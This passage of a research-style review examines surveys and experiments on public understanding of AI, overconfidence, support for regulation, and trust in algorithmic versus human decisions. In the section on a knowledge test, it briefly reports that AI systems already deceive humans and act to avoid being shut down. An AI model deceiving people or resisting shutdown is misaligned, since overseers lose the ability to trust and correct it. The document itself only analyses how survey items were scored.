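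The wording of the question also affects how well people say they understand AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 US citizens, 62% said they understood what AI is "a great deal" or "a fair amount". In an older American poll by Public First, only 32% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. Some of the gap may be because people had less experience of chatbots at the time of the older poll. But it's also much easier to feel that you understand what something is than that you could explain it. Asking people how informed they feel produces even lower figures. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2022), fewer than 15% felt mostly or very informed about various aspects of AI, though this too was before ChatGPT.

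In YouGov's American survey, 80% of adults under 30 said they understood what AI is, compared with 48% of those 65 and over, and 70% of men said so, compared with 56% of women. Older people and women also made more mistakes in the Dutch survey. The two surveys are too far apart in time, place and wording to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with some link between how much people think they understand and how much they know.

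### Measuring overconfidence

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project at Rutgers University, asked people how well they understood AI and also tested their knowledge of it. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the team surveyed 5,154 US adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. The sample was non-probability, meaning that a company filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region instead of drawing people at random. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population on these traits and on education, internet use and type of area. Weighting can't correct for every difference, and people who take online surveys may well be more familiar with AI than other adults.

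In this sample, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48% right. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%.

The 59% is a share of people and the 48% is a share of statements, so the 11-point difference doesn't measure how overconfident Americans are. Very different publics could produce the same two figures, as these invented examples show.

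| | Say they understand the basics | Average score of those who say so | Average score of everyone else | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 59% | 62% | 28% | 48% |
| Public B | 59% | 40% | 60% | 48% |

People may have a good sense of whether they understand AI, or those who claim to understand it may know less than people who don't claim to. The Rutgers team could find out which is closer to the truth by comparing the scores of people who did and didn't claim to understand the basics.

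The size of the gap also depends on how hard the statements are. Searchlight's easiest question was what chatbots do, and 86% of people knew that they use AI to write text and answer questions. Adding six statements that easy would have raised the Rutgers average to about 61%, above the share who claimed understanding, without anyone knowing more about AI.

Researchers can measure overconfidence in individuals by putting what people know and what they think they know on the same scale. After the test, they could ask each person how many of the 12 statements she thinks she got right and subtract her actual score. If she guesses nine and got six, she overestimated herself by three. Or they could ask how sure she is of each answer and check whether she is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. Luck still plays a large part in a test of 12 statements, so some of the lowest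 scorers will look overconfident when they were only unlucky.

The figures for daily users are more informative because the Rutgers team compared groups on the same question and the same test. Daily users make up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else must have claimed to understand the basics, with an average score of about 48%. Daily users were therefore about 31 points more likely to claim understanding but scored only about one point higher. Knowledge of these 12 statements can't be the main reason people who use AI every day feel that they understand it.

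Respondents may have known things the test didn't cover. A person who uses a chatbot every day learns how to phrase a request and which tasks it tends to get wrong, and could reasonably call that "the basics of how AI works".

Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded, "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge." The survey can't establish that use is the cause. People who are comfortable with technology may take up AI sooner, and younger people may both use AI more and be readier to say they understand it. A stronger test would give randomly selected non-users free access and encouragement to use AI, then compare their confidence and knowledge scores with those of other non-users a few months later.

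### What a score of 48% means

If respondents had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", a score of 48% is slightly worse than tossing a coin. A person who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 on average. A score of 48% would require a *k* of minus 4%, which is impossible. Respondents must therefore have held false beliefs about some of the statements, which cancelled out whatever they knew.

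The same score might be respectable if respondents could also answer "not sure". Suppose they got 48% of the statements right and 12% wrong, and answered "not sure" to the other 40%. They would have been right four times out of five when they gave an answer, so they wouldn't seem overconfident. Rutgers University doesn't mention a "not sure" option in its announcement of the 2026 results.

In the 2024 wave, according to Schumann, who reported on it for the university, people could mark each of eight statements, three of them true, as accurate, inaccurate or not sure. The team classed 27% of respondents as having low knowledge (up to two correct answers), 51% as medium (three or four) and 23% as high (five or more). Someone who answered "not sure" to everything would score zero. Someone who marked all eight statements as inaccurate, perhaps out of a general distrust of claims about AI, would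 get five right and count as high-knowledge. Because the number of statements changed, comparing the 2024 and 2026 scores can't show whether Americans learned anything in between, even though the share who say they understand the basics has gone up.

People can also underestimate what they know about AI. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, summarise a 2020 study by Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba, in which most Australians had a sufficient working understanding of AI even if they described themselves as lacking knowledge. People may have been more modest about their knowledge before they could use AI chatbots. "Sufficient" also depends on the researchers' threshold, so the result is weak grounds for concluding that Australians are more modest than Americans.

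### The missing question about developers

None of these pollsters asked whether the people who build AI understand it. Surveys rarely measure directly the belief that AI is unknowable, although it may be the belief most obviously relevant to regulation. For example, Rutgers University reports that 59% of adults want AI strictly regulated, but its published figures don't show how many of those adults think nobody understands it.

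Pollsters' caution about technical questions may be part of the reason. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that her team asks the public about broad attitudes and "nothing terribly technical". She imagined a retired aunt who, on hearing "AI recognises patterns in data", would want to know what data and patterns are. But a question about developers needs no jargon. A pollster could ask, "When a chatbot gives an answer, do the people who built it know why it gave that answer?" and offer "fully", "partly", "not at all" and "not sure". The question would need the option "partly" because that is the most accurate answer for today's large models, and a yes-or-no question would leave it out.

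The closest existing survey questions don't measure whether people think developers understand their AI systems. In the Wisconsin survey, 46% disagreed that generative AI systems are transparent about how they produce content, and 25% agreed. But a person could think that a chatbot doesn't tell users how it works and still believe that its makers fully understand it. Eom and colleagues also found that 42% agreed that these systems can only do what humans tell them to do, but this is a belief about human control, not about how well developers understand the systems.

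In response to Searchlight's question, 72% of the Americans surveyed chose a database, a script or a hidden human writer as the explanation for a chatbot's answers. If any of these explanations were right, a chatbot's makers could easily trace exactly why it said what it did. This is indirect evidence that either the belief that AI is unknowable is less common than news coverage would suggest, or many people believe both that chatbots look up their answers and that nobody understands how they work.

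## Surveys that link beliefs to support for regulation

Most Americans want their government to do more about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. When the center asked mostly the same people again in June and July, 68% said "too little", according to its summer topline report, a rise small enough to be chance. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent.

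This support is older than ChatGPT. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) discussed a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 Americans in which 71% backed national regulation of AI, although respondents admitted they knew little about it. The questions in these surveys differ too much to show a trend, but people evidently can want rules for AI without understanding in detail how it works.

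Annenberg's spring figures show which differences between people go with different answers.

| Groups compared, spring 2026 | Say the government has done too little | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be very negative / very positive | 83% / 43% | 40 points |
| Democrats / Republicans | 77% / 53% | 24 points |
| Aged 65 and over / aged 30 to 49 | 73% / 57% | 16 points |
| Didn't use AI in the past month / used it many times or almost daily | 67% / 60% | 7 points |

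Only 7% of respondents expected a very positive impact, so the 43% figure is based on fewer than a hundred people. Even in that group, 53% thought the amount of regulation was about right, so at most 4% thought there was too much.

People agree much less about who should make the rules. In the spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% weren't sure. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 42% weren't sure, compared with 28% of heavy users. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found the same combination in an earlier Fox News poll, where eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate.

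British results are similar. *How do people feel about AI?* reports a survey in which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents in autumn 2024 what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI. Respondents could choose several answers. The most common was laws and regulation, chosen by 72%, up from 62% two years earlier. Fewer chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) or information on how a system had reached a decision about them (61%). The question doesn't directly measure support for regulation, since a person can want strict laws and still expect to feel uneasy about AI. The cause of the ten-point rise is uncertain. ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys, but people in 2024 were also more worried about several other things, including the safety of their personal data.

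When asked who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely, 58% of the British sample chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop it. Respondents aged 18 to 44 favoured companies over regulators, and those over 55 favoured regulators. When nearly everyone wants rules, no belief can predict much about who supports them. Beliefs may better predict which rules people want and whom they trust to set them.

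The British survey also shows that concern about opacity varies by use. Respondents ticked their concerns about each of eight uses of AI. Difficulty in understanding how decisions are reached was ticked by 54% for systems that assess loan repayment, 54% for systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits, and 41% for systems that predict cancer risk from a scan. If concern followed technical opacity, it would be higher for the cancer systems, because software that reads scans usually relies on large neural networks, while a loan model can be simple enough for an expert to read. People may want reasons most when they can imagine an unfair refusal. They may also tick fewer concerns about a system they like, and 85% saw earlier detection of cancer as a benefit. Only 18% had heard of the welfare systems before, so most respondents were judging those systems just after learning about them.

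### High scorers and self-described experts

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the main results of a survey that, unlike these polls, tested what people know. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tight limits on advanced AI. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for it in autumn 2025. Of those surveyed, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until there is proof of safety.

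Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) breaks down the answers by respondents' knowledge of AI. Respondents said whether AI already has each of 16 abilities, will have it within some number of years, or never will. The firm rated knowledge as high for the 24% who got at least 12 right, low for the 15% who got seven or fewer right, and medium for everyone else.

The later questions were about two kinds of future AI system. "Expert-level" AI would pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled people across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman" AI would far exceed the best people at almost all mental tasks.

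| | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI should wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, or never be built | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Most popular choice to decide on expert-level AI | International scientific organisations | International scientific organisations | The technology companies developing it |

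High scorers were more cautious and more impressed by the best-known benefit. Bryson Gillette gives a similar breakdown of caution about expert-level AI, but the high scorers' answers there add up to 109%, so at least one figure must be wrong.

Unlike high tested knowledge, high self-rated knowledge went with less caution about AI. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of AI, as did 39% of low scorers on the knowledge test, 39% of daily users and 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning. The people least attached to current plans for expert-level AI also tended to rate their own knowledge low. This pattern would be expected if overconfident people see less need for oversight.

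### How far to trust the finding

The sponsor's aims are a reason to treat the results with caution, but they probably didn't produce the high level of support, since Annenberg got a similar result with a neutral question. Respondents did read some alarming material before they answered. In the description of superhuman AI, they read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits. Everyone read the same descriptions, so these can't easily explain why high and low scorers differed, unless high scorers read them more attentively.

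A bigger problem is that the test partly measures the worries that its scores appear to predict. Two of the abilities on the list were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, and Bryson Gillette counted "AI already can" as the correct answer to both. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous is likely to give that answer, and so earn two points, whether or not they have read any research.

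Two items can matter even in a 16-item test, because questions that most people get right do little to separate high scorers from the rest. Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, but just under half got the deception question right, and fewer got the one about shutdown. Hard questions like these have more effect on who reaches 12. Bryson Gillette could check whether the two items matter by rescoring the test without them and seeing how much of the gap remains.

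Careless answering could produce the same pattern. Some people in any online survey click without reading. They would do badly on a 16-item test, and their scattered answers to other questions would show too little support for popular rules and too much for unpopular ones. Low scorers did look lukewarm in this way, as they were less moved by the prospect of either extinction or curing diseases. A few careless or boastful people will also tick "expert". Self-described experts resembled low scorers even on a question of prediction, with 25% of self-described experts and 26% of low scorers thinking something would prevent expert-level AI from being developed, compared with 8% of high scorers.

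Some self-described experts surely are experts. People who work in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, and they may know a great deal and also have jobs that depend on it. Bryson Gillette doesn't report how the self-described experts scored on the test, so the published results don't show how many were overconfident.

Respondents could support several policies at once. Since 73% backed heavily regulated development and 64% backed a pause, at least 37% must have backed both. These policies are compatible, since a pause could come first. Heavy regulation and no regulation are harder to reconcile, but at least a few AI workers must have supported both, because heavily regulated development was their most popular approach and more than half supported unrestricted development. The 46% and 39% are therefore not the shares of each group who would choose to have no rules.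 With about 300 low scorers in the sample, the difference between the two figures could also be chance. Rutgers University reports a cleaner contrast, with 59% favouring strict regulation and 25% favouring minimal regulation.

The finding about technology companies is open to the same doubts. Low scorers chose them more often than any other body, but the lead could be small, and people who know little about AI may reasonably pick the one body that clearly understands the product. That would suggest that people who can't judge a system themselves look for someone who can, and don't always mind if it is the company selling the system.

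### Values and perceived benefit

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) compares several possible influences on these attitudes at once. It uses a May 2021 online survey of 3,524 US adults and a structural equation model, which estimates the strength of each proposed link between variables.

The researchers measured individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology indirectly, by asking respondents four questions about each value. The model treats whatever the four answers have in common as the value. The researchers assumed that these values, and traits such as age, income and political orientation, affect how much people think AI will benefit them and society. They also assumed that the values, traits and perceived benefits all affect support for using AI, for managing it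 carefully and for having the government regulate it. They estimated the strengths of these effects that best reproduced the correlations in the survey answers, then removed one set of effects at a time to see how much worse the model performed.

| Version of the model | Share of the variation in support for government regulation that it explains |
|---|---|
| Full model | 20% |
| Without arrows from values | 8% |
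| Without arrows from perceived benefit to the three outcomes | 19% |

Values mattered a good deal in this model, but the benefits people expected from AI added almost nothing. The full model explained only a fifth of the variation.

This seems to conflict with Annenberg's 40-point gap between people who expect AI to do harm and people who expect it to do good. But Annenberg's comparison doesn't control for party or values, which may explain some of the gap. People also had less reason to think about AI in 2021, so an expectation that hardly mattered then may matter now that half the country uses chatbots.

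Older and more conservative respondents were less keen on both using AI and having the government regulate it. People who are wary of a technology don't demand regulation if they are equally wary of government. Both groups of respondents supported "careful management" more than government regulation, and GovAI found low to middling trust in both governments and technology companies across many surveys. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues didn't include trust in institutions in their model, so such trust may account for some of what they attribute to values.

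The model has no measure of knowledge either, but the researchers also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a course in AI. On a five-point scale, the students' support for the use of AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's, but their support for government regulation of AI in general differed by only 0.02 points. When asked about specific uses, the students were much more likely than the public to want government regulation of predictive policing and autonomous weapons, whereas the public's answers varied little from one use to another. Technical training may therefore affect which uses people want regulated more than whether they want regulation at all. However, the students were also younger, richer and less individualistic than the public, and 81% were male, so training may not be the reason.

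One of the short descriptions in this survey mentioned opacity. Before answering questions about medical AI, people read that such systems might make mistakes "without doctors understanding why". The public's support for regulating medical AI was still similar to its support for regulating other uses. Nobody saw a version without that phrase, so the comparison can't show whether the phrase had an effect.

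The British survey has two rough measures of knowledge. People who had heard of a particular use of AI were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns in six of the eight cases, but people with a degree were less likely to think so for most uses. A researcher could therefore conclude that knowledge makes people more favourable to AI or less favourable, depending on which measure she used.

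### What predicts support in Germany

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, relied more on the data to determine how survey answers are linked. They analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, carried out in June 2023 for the federal government. They used a Bayesian network, in which each survey question is a point and an arrow from one question to another means that the first answer helps to predict the second. They ruled out some arrows in advance, so that the network couldn't show an opinion about AI influencing someone's age or vote. A computer then scored many arrangements of arrows on how well they fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity. It repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the final network kept the arrows that appeared consistently.

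Once arrows connect the survey answers, a researcher can fix one answer and see how the probabilities of the others change. Overall, 90% of respondents said there should be legal requirements for AI.

| Answer fixed in the network | Predicted support for legal requirements |
|---|---|
| EU rules on AI are not strict enough | 93% |
| EU rules on AI are too strict | 73% |
| Would vote for a left-wing party | 94% |
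| Would vote for a right-wing party | 88% |
| Has recently seen or heard about AI in the media | 92% |
| Has not | 82% |

Cremaschi and colleagues also calculated how much each answer contributes to predicting support. Respondents' view of EU rules contributed the most (32.9%), followed by voting intention (13.4%) and media exposure (12.3%). Feeling well informed about AI contributed 0.5%, but the survey didn't test respondents' actual knowledge.

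The paper defines these percentages as shares of the total variance in support, but the probabilities it reports imply much smaller numbers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, 90% support gives a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The variance between groups with different views of the EU rules is the average squared distance of each group's support from 90%, weighted by group size. This is about 0.004, or 4% to 5% of the total. The published 32.9% therefore appears to be a share of the much smaller variance that the network can predict. Views of the EU rules are still the best predictor in the network, but they do little to predict which Germans oppose legal requirements.

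The link is also close to circular, because someone who thinks the EU's rules are too strict is already expressing doubts about legal requirements. About 77% of respondents hadn't heard of the EU's plans, yet only 8% answered "don't know" when asked whether the plans were strict enough. Most of those who gave an opinion can't have been assessing the policy in detail, and were probably saying how much regulation they like in general.

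Fear that AI will become uncontrollable contributed only 0.4% to predicting whether people wanted legal requirements at all. But 48% of those who strongly agreed that they had this fear thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. This fits the idea that beliefs predict what kind of rules people want better than whether they want any. Part of the reason is that when 90% of people answer a yes-or-no question the same way, there is little variation for any belief to predict. Governments would learn more from such surveys by asking people to choose between real alternatives.

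### Expecting AI to be built anyway

Many people who expect expert-level AI still want it heavily regulated, although fatalism could lower demand for regulation if people see no point in trying to control something that is coming regardless. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 75% expected expert-level AI to be developed, and only 15% thought something would prevent it. Since 73% supported heavily regulated development, at least 48% both expected expert-level AI and wanted heavy regulation. About half expected development to be fast and with minimal safeguards, so at least a fifth expected minimal safeguards but wanted heavy regulation.

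High scorers were the most likely to expect expert-level AI (86%, compared with 59% of low scorers) and also the most likely to want superhuman AI held back. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a sense of inevitability made people give up on rules, although the doubts about the test apply here too.

None of these surveys measures resignation, which is different from expectation. People who expect a harm may want more protection against it. Even people who feel digital resignation would probably support a law giving them control over their data if a pollster offered one, because saying yes takes no effort. Their resignation would be easier to see in whether they do things like appeal against a decision or write to a politician.

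Two survey results could reflect resignation, or just anger at the people in charge. In the British survey, half of the respondents said that decisions about AI didn't represent their views and values, while 27% felt represented. Bryson Gillette found that one in five Americans trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, rising to 35% among those who had never used AI.

Cremaschi and colleagues also used their network to predict the opinions of ten imaginary types of people. One was a person over 60 who had no interest in AI, had seen no recent news about it and did not intend to vote for the left or the right. The network predicted that this person would have a relatively high fear of uncontrollable AI but relatively low support for legal requirements. A resigned person might answer this way, but so might someone who finds the subject unpleasant and hasn't thought about laws.

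O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test fatalism. The theory behind two of their values treats it as one of four basic outlooks, but the questions they borrowed leave it out. They did ask, in a question about scepticism towards technology, whether technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable". A person could agree because she thinks someone should start managing it or that nobody can. A pollster could distinguish these reasons by asking whether strict laws would change what AI companies do, and whether complaining about an AI decision could change the result.

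### Why the arrows don't show causes

The arrows in both models don't establish causation, because the researchers decided in advance which directions to allow. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape opinions about AI rather than the reverse, and asked about values first so that thinking about AI wouldn't affect the answers. The assumption is sensible, since few people get their basic values from their experience with AI. But the researchers point out that a model with different arrows can fit the same answers equally well, and they justify their choice of directions mainly with theory.

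The direction of causation is far less clear for beliefs about AI itself. People who fear losing control of AI may conclude that the law is too weak, or they may start to fear losing control after learning that the law is weak. The German data would look much the same in either case, and Cremaschi and colleagues accept that interviews from a single point in time can't show which belief leads to the other. The direction is also unclear for knowledge, because people who already want AI regulated may read more about its failures and so do well on a test that asks whether AI can deceive.

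Interviewing the same people more than once lets researchers see which opinion changes first. Annenberg has done this with 1,241 people and could check whether those who became more pessimistic about AI between spring and summer also became more likely to say the government had done too little. So far it has published only the overall changes. Demand for one restriction grew sharply without a general rise in pessimism about AI. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in those four months, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country slipped from 42% to 39%, a change that may be due to chance.

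## Experiments on felt understanding of machines and people

Experiments can test for causes in a way that one-off surveys can't. Several teams have used them to study why people seem to worry less about how a judge reaches a decision than about how a computer program does, even though nobody can directly observe a judge's thinking. One possible reason is that people think they understand judges.

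### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002 by asking people to explain things they thought they understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zips and can openers. They then explained step by step how four of them work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell on average. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

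Psychologists still disagree about why people overrate their understanding of how things work. On the traditional account, people recognise roughly what kind of thing they are dealing with and mistake this for knowing how it works. Gaviria and Corredor point out that this doesn't explain why graduates overrate their understanding of their own field but not of everyday things such as wifi. People also overrate their knowledge of topics that they think their community understands well. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, summarise research in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it. People who hear that AI's designers can't explain it may therefore feel that they understand it less, although they have learned nothing about how it works.

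Zemla and Corral suspected that people also confuse knowing how a device works with knowing how to use it. They asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices, such as staplers and cars. The half who saw pictures of the whole devices gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7, and the half who saw the devices with their parts exposed gave 4.22. Chatbot users see a text box and replies but never any parts, which may help explain why daily users in the Rutgers survey were much more likely than other people to say they understood AI, though they didn't know much more about it.

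### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, first tested whether people demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. They ran three experiments, each with about 200 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents read about a decision made by either a human or an algorithm, then rated their agreement with three statements. One was that the decision-maker should have to explain exactly how it weighed the information.

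| Decision | Demand for transparency from a human (out of 7) | From an algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, for sentencing | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.62 |
| Screening job applicants' video interviews | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.93 |
| Making a diagnosis from medical scans | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.34 |

People asked more of the algorithm each time, but they also asked a lot of the humans, with every average well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Some respondents may also have asked less of the judge because they doubted that a judge could say exactly how much weight each fact received, whereas a program might have actual weights to report.

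To test felt understanding, the researchers gave 400 other people a version of the rate-explain-rate procedure about parole. Half read that it is rather easy to evaluate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and that ordinary people are pretty good at it. The other half read that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are very bad at it. Respondents then learned that either a judge or an algorithm makes the evaluation, and rated how well they understood the process. Next they explained it step by step, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck, and rated their understanding again.

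| | Felt understanding before explaining (out of 7) | After explaining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, "easy" task | 4.64 | 3.26 | 1.4 |
| Algorithm, "easy" task | 3.96 | 3.23 | 0.7 |
| Judge, "difficult" task | 3.76 | 3.29 | 0.5 |
| Algorithm, "difficult" task | 3.99 | 3.08 | 0.9 |

People who read that the task was easy felt they understood the judge better than the algorithm, but people who read that it was difficult showed no reliable difference. After trying to explain, all four groups rated their understanding about equally low.

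People also overrated their understanding of the algorithm, though in the "easy" group their first rating was lower than for the judge. The procedure may explain some of the fall in ratings, since respondents read the words "might have changed your mind" before giving their second rating. But everyone read the same words, so the wording can't explain why the judge's rating started higher.

### Whether people project their own reasoning

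Bonezzi and colleagues think the cause is projection. In their view, people asked about a judge imagine how they would do the task and assume that the judge does something similar. They have a vague but comfortable sense of their own reasoning, so they feel they understand the judge's. An algorithm seems too unlike them for them to make the same assumption.

The parole results fit this account, because the "easy" or "difficult" message changed felt understanding of the judge by almost a full point but barely changed felt understanding of the algorithm. They also fit a simpler account. The message was about how good ordinary people are at the task, so respondents may have drawn a conclusion about humans in general, including judges, without consulting their own reasoning. Because every respondent read one of the two messages, the results can't show whether "easy" raised felt understanding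 of the judge or "difficult" lowered it.

Another experiment, with 400 people, tested projection more directly. Some respondents first wrote about how they fundamentally differ from a radiologist, or from an AI algorithm that reads scans. Without this exercise, felt understanding was 4.17 for the radiologist and 3.23 for the algorithm. With it, the radiologist's rating was 3.25, while the algorithm's hardly changed. This is what we would expect if people were projecting, but the exercise may also have reminded them that they lack a radiologist's medical training, which would make them feel ignorant about scans even if they had not been projecting.

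In a final experiment, 300 people imagined that they had applied for a job and failed a video screening. They rated their trust in a recruiter's decision at 4.05 and in an algorithm's at 2.88, a gap of about 1.2 points. A statistical analysis attributed 0.44 points of this gap, a little over a third, to felt understanding, so most of the gap had other sources. That share is uncertain, because trusting recruiters may lead people to say they understand them.

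Three of these experiments measured demand for transparency but not felt understanding, while the parole and radiology experiments measured felt understanding but not demand. People plausibly demand less transparency from judges because they think they understand them, but the two sets of results alone don't show this. A direct test would ask participants what a judge and an algorithm should have to explain, either before or after the participants had tried to explain the process themselves.

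### Brief explanations of medical AI

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) report five experiments with 2,699 people in total. They found the same illusion about doctors. They also found that people were less willing to use an algorithm than a doctor, partly because they felt they understood the algorithm less.

They then tried to close the gap with short explanations of how a doctor or an algorithm checks a mole for skin cancer. One was a diagram of the algorithm comparing a photo of the mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. In one experiment, people who saw an explanation rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 4.20 for people who didn't, and were as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor. In another, an explanation only halved the gap in willingness, from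 about one point to half a point.

The researchers also ran two Google ads for a real skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. About 3.3% of the people who saw the first ad clicked on it, compared with 6.4% for the second. That is a large effect for a few extra words, but Google's software decides who sees which ad, so the two audiences may have differed. Clicking on the ad also doesn't show that someone would trust the app's diagnosis.

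In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) asked 200 patients at a Chinese public hospital whether they wanted a pharmacist or a robot to mix the drugs for their infusion, and 187 chose the pharmacist. The patients had heard that both options were free and performed equally well, so even a mild preference was enough to determine their choice. Their average trust in the robots was moderate, at 3.95 out of 7.

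Gong and colleagues followed this with online experiments in which people imagined being ill. In one, 130 people answered three multiple-choice questions about how the pharmacist or the robot prepares drugs. They felt they understood the pharmacist better (5.24, compared with 4.41 for the robot), but their average scores were 1.14 out of 3 for the pharmacist and 0.95 for the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. Each question had three options, so guessing would produce an average of 1, and people apparently knew almost nothing about how either prepares drugs.

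In another of these experiments, felt understanding of the pharmacist fell from 5.65 to 4.51 after people tried to explain the process, while felt understanding of the robot stayed at about 3.3. The pharmacist still scored clearly higher than the robot, unlike the judge in the parole experiment. People may have been right to keep some confidence in their understanding of the pharmacist, since most can picture a person drawing liquid into a syringe.

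A consent form that described the process raised felt understanding of the robot from 3.72 to 5.19. Gong and colleagues conclude that such forms increase trust, but they infer this from a statistical model and don't report a direct comparison of trust with and without the form. They also suggest that hospitals could just reassure patients that an explanation is available, because this may create an illusion of understanding even in patients who never read it. This would probably work, but it would defeat the purpose of informed consent.

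*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen an AI system's explanations felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases. By contrast, most of the Austrian participants who questioned a researcher about an algorithm didn't feel they understood it better afterwards. People who ask their own questions may discover gaps that a diagram hides. If so, a company that wants to reassure its customers has reason to show them a diagram rather than take their questions.

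### A rejected applicant and a denied benefit

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American research organisation RAND, used a much larger sample of 5,000 US adults, with quotas to match the population. Each person read two stories. In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an unemployed person's claim as possible fraud and denied it. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI algorithm made each decision.

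| Share who said the process | Job: human | Job: AI | Benefits: human | Benefits: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was unfair | 23% | 65% | 42% | 70% |
| Was not transparent | 51% | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| May miss the best candidates, or make too many errors | 60% | 80% | 56% | 72% |
| May be biased against certain groups | 53% | 55% | 44% | 47% |

The 28-point gap in perceived unfairness for benefits is slightly inflated because people who had already read about an AI recruiter judged the second algorithm more harshly. Among people who had first read about human recruiters, the gap was 25 points.

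Respondents saw the algorithm as somewhat less transparent than the humans but much less fair, so perceived opacity alone probably can't explain the harsher verdict. They also seem to have excused opacity in humans. The published percentages imply that, among people who thought the process was not transparent, about 32% called it unfair when the recruiters were human and about 77% when the recruiter was an AI. This comparison groups people by their own answers rather than at random, but the result is what one would expect if people feel they understand a human recruiter even when the recruiter tells them nothing.

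Treyger and colleagues also asked all participants whether using AI to make decisions about individuals requires greater oversight. About 57% of those who had read only about human decision-makers agreed, compared with 80% of those who had read about two algorithms. Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, this is good evidence that stories of bad algorithmic decisions increase support for oversight. It isn't evidence that beliefs about opacity do so, because the stories also made algorithms look unfair and inaccurate. Reading about two algorithms also reduced people's confidence in government and technology companies, two of the bodies that might provide oversight, to make sure that AI serves the public.

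The RAND team wondered whether people would resign themselves to a computer's decision instead of challenging it. They found little sign of this. Among people who thought the benefits decision was unfair, 87% said they would probably complain or appeal if an algorithm had made it, compared with 80% if humans had. These answers were hypothetical, and real claimants would also have to find the right form.

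### From algorithms to chatbots

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, asked 948 people in Britain to judge answers to questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Participants didn't know that ChatGPT had written some of the answers in the name of the real speakers, and on average they found those more authentic, coherent and relevant than the speakers' own. They then answered questions about AI, learned which answers were fake, and answered the questions about AI again.

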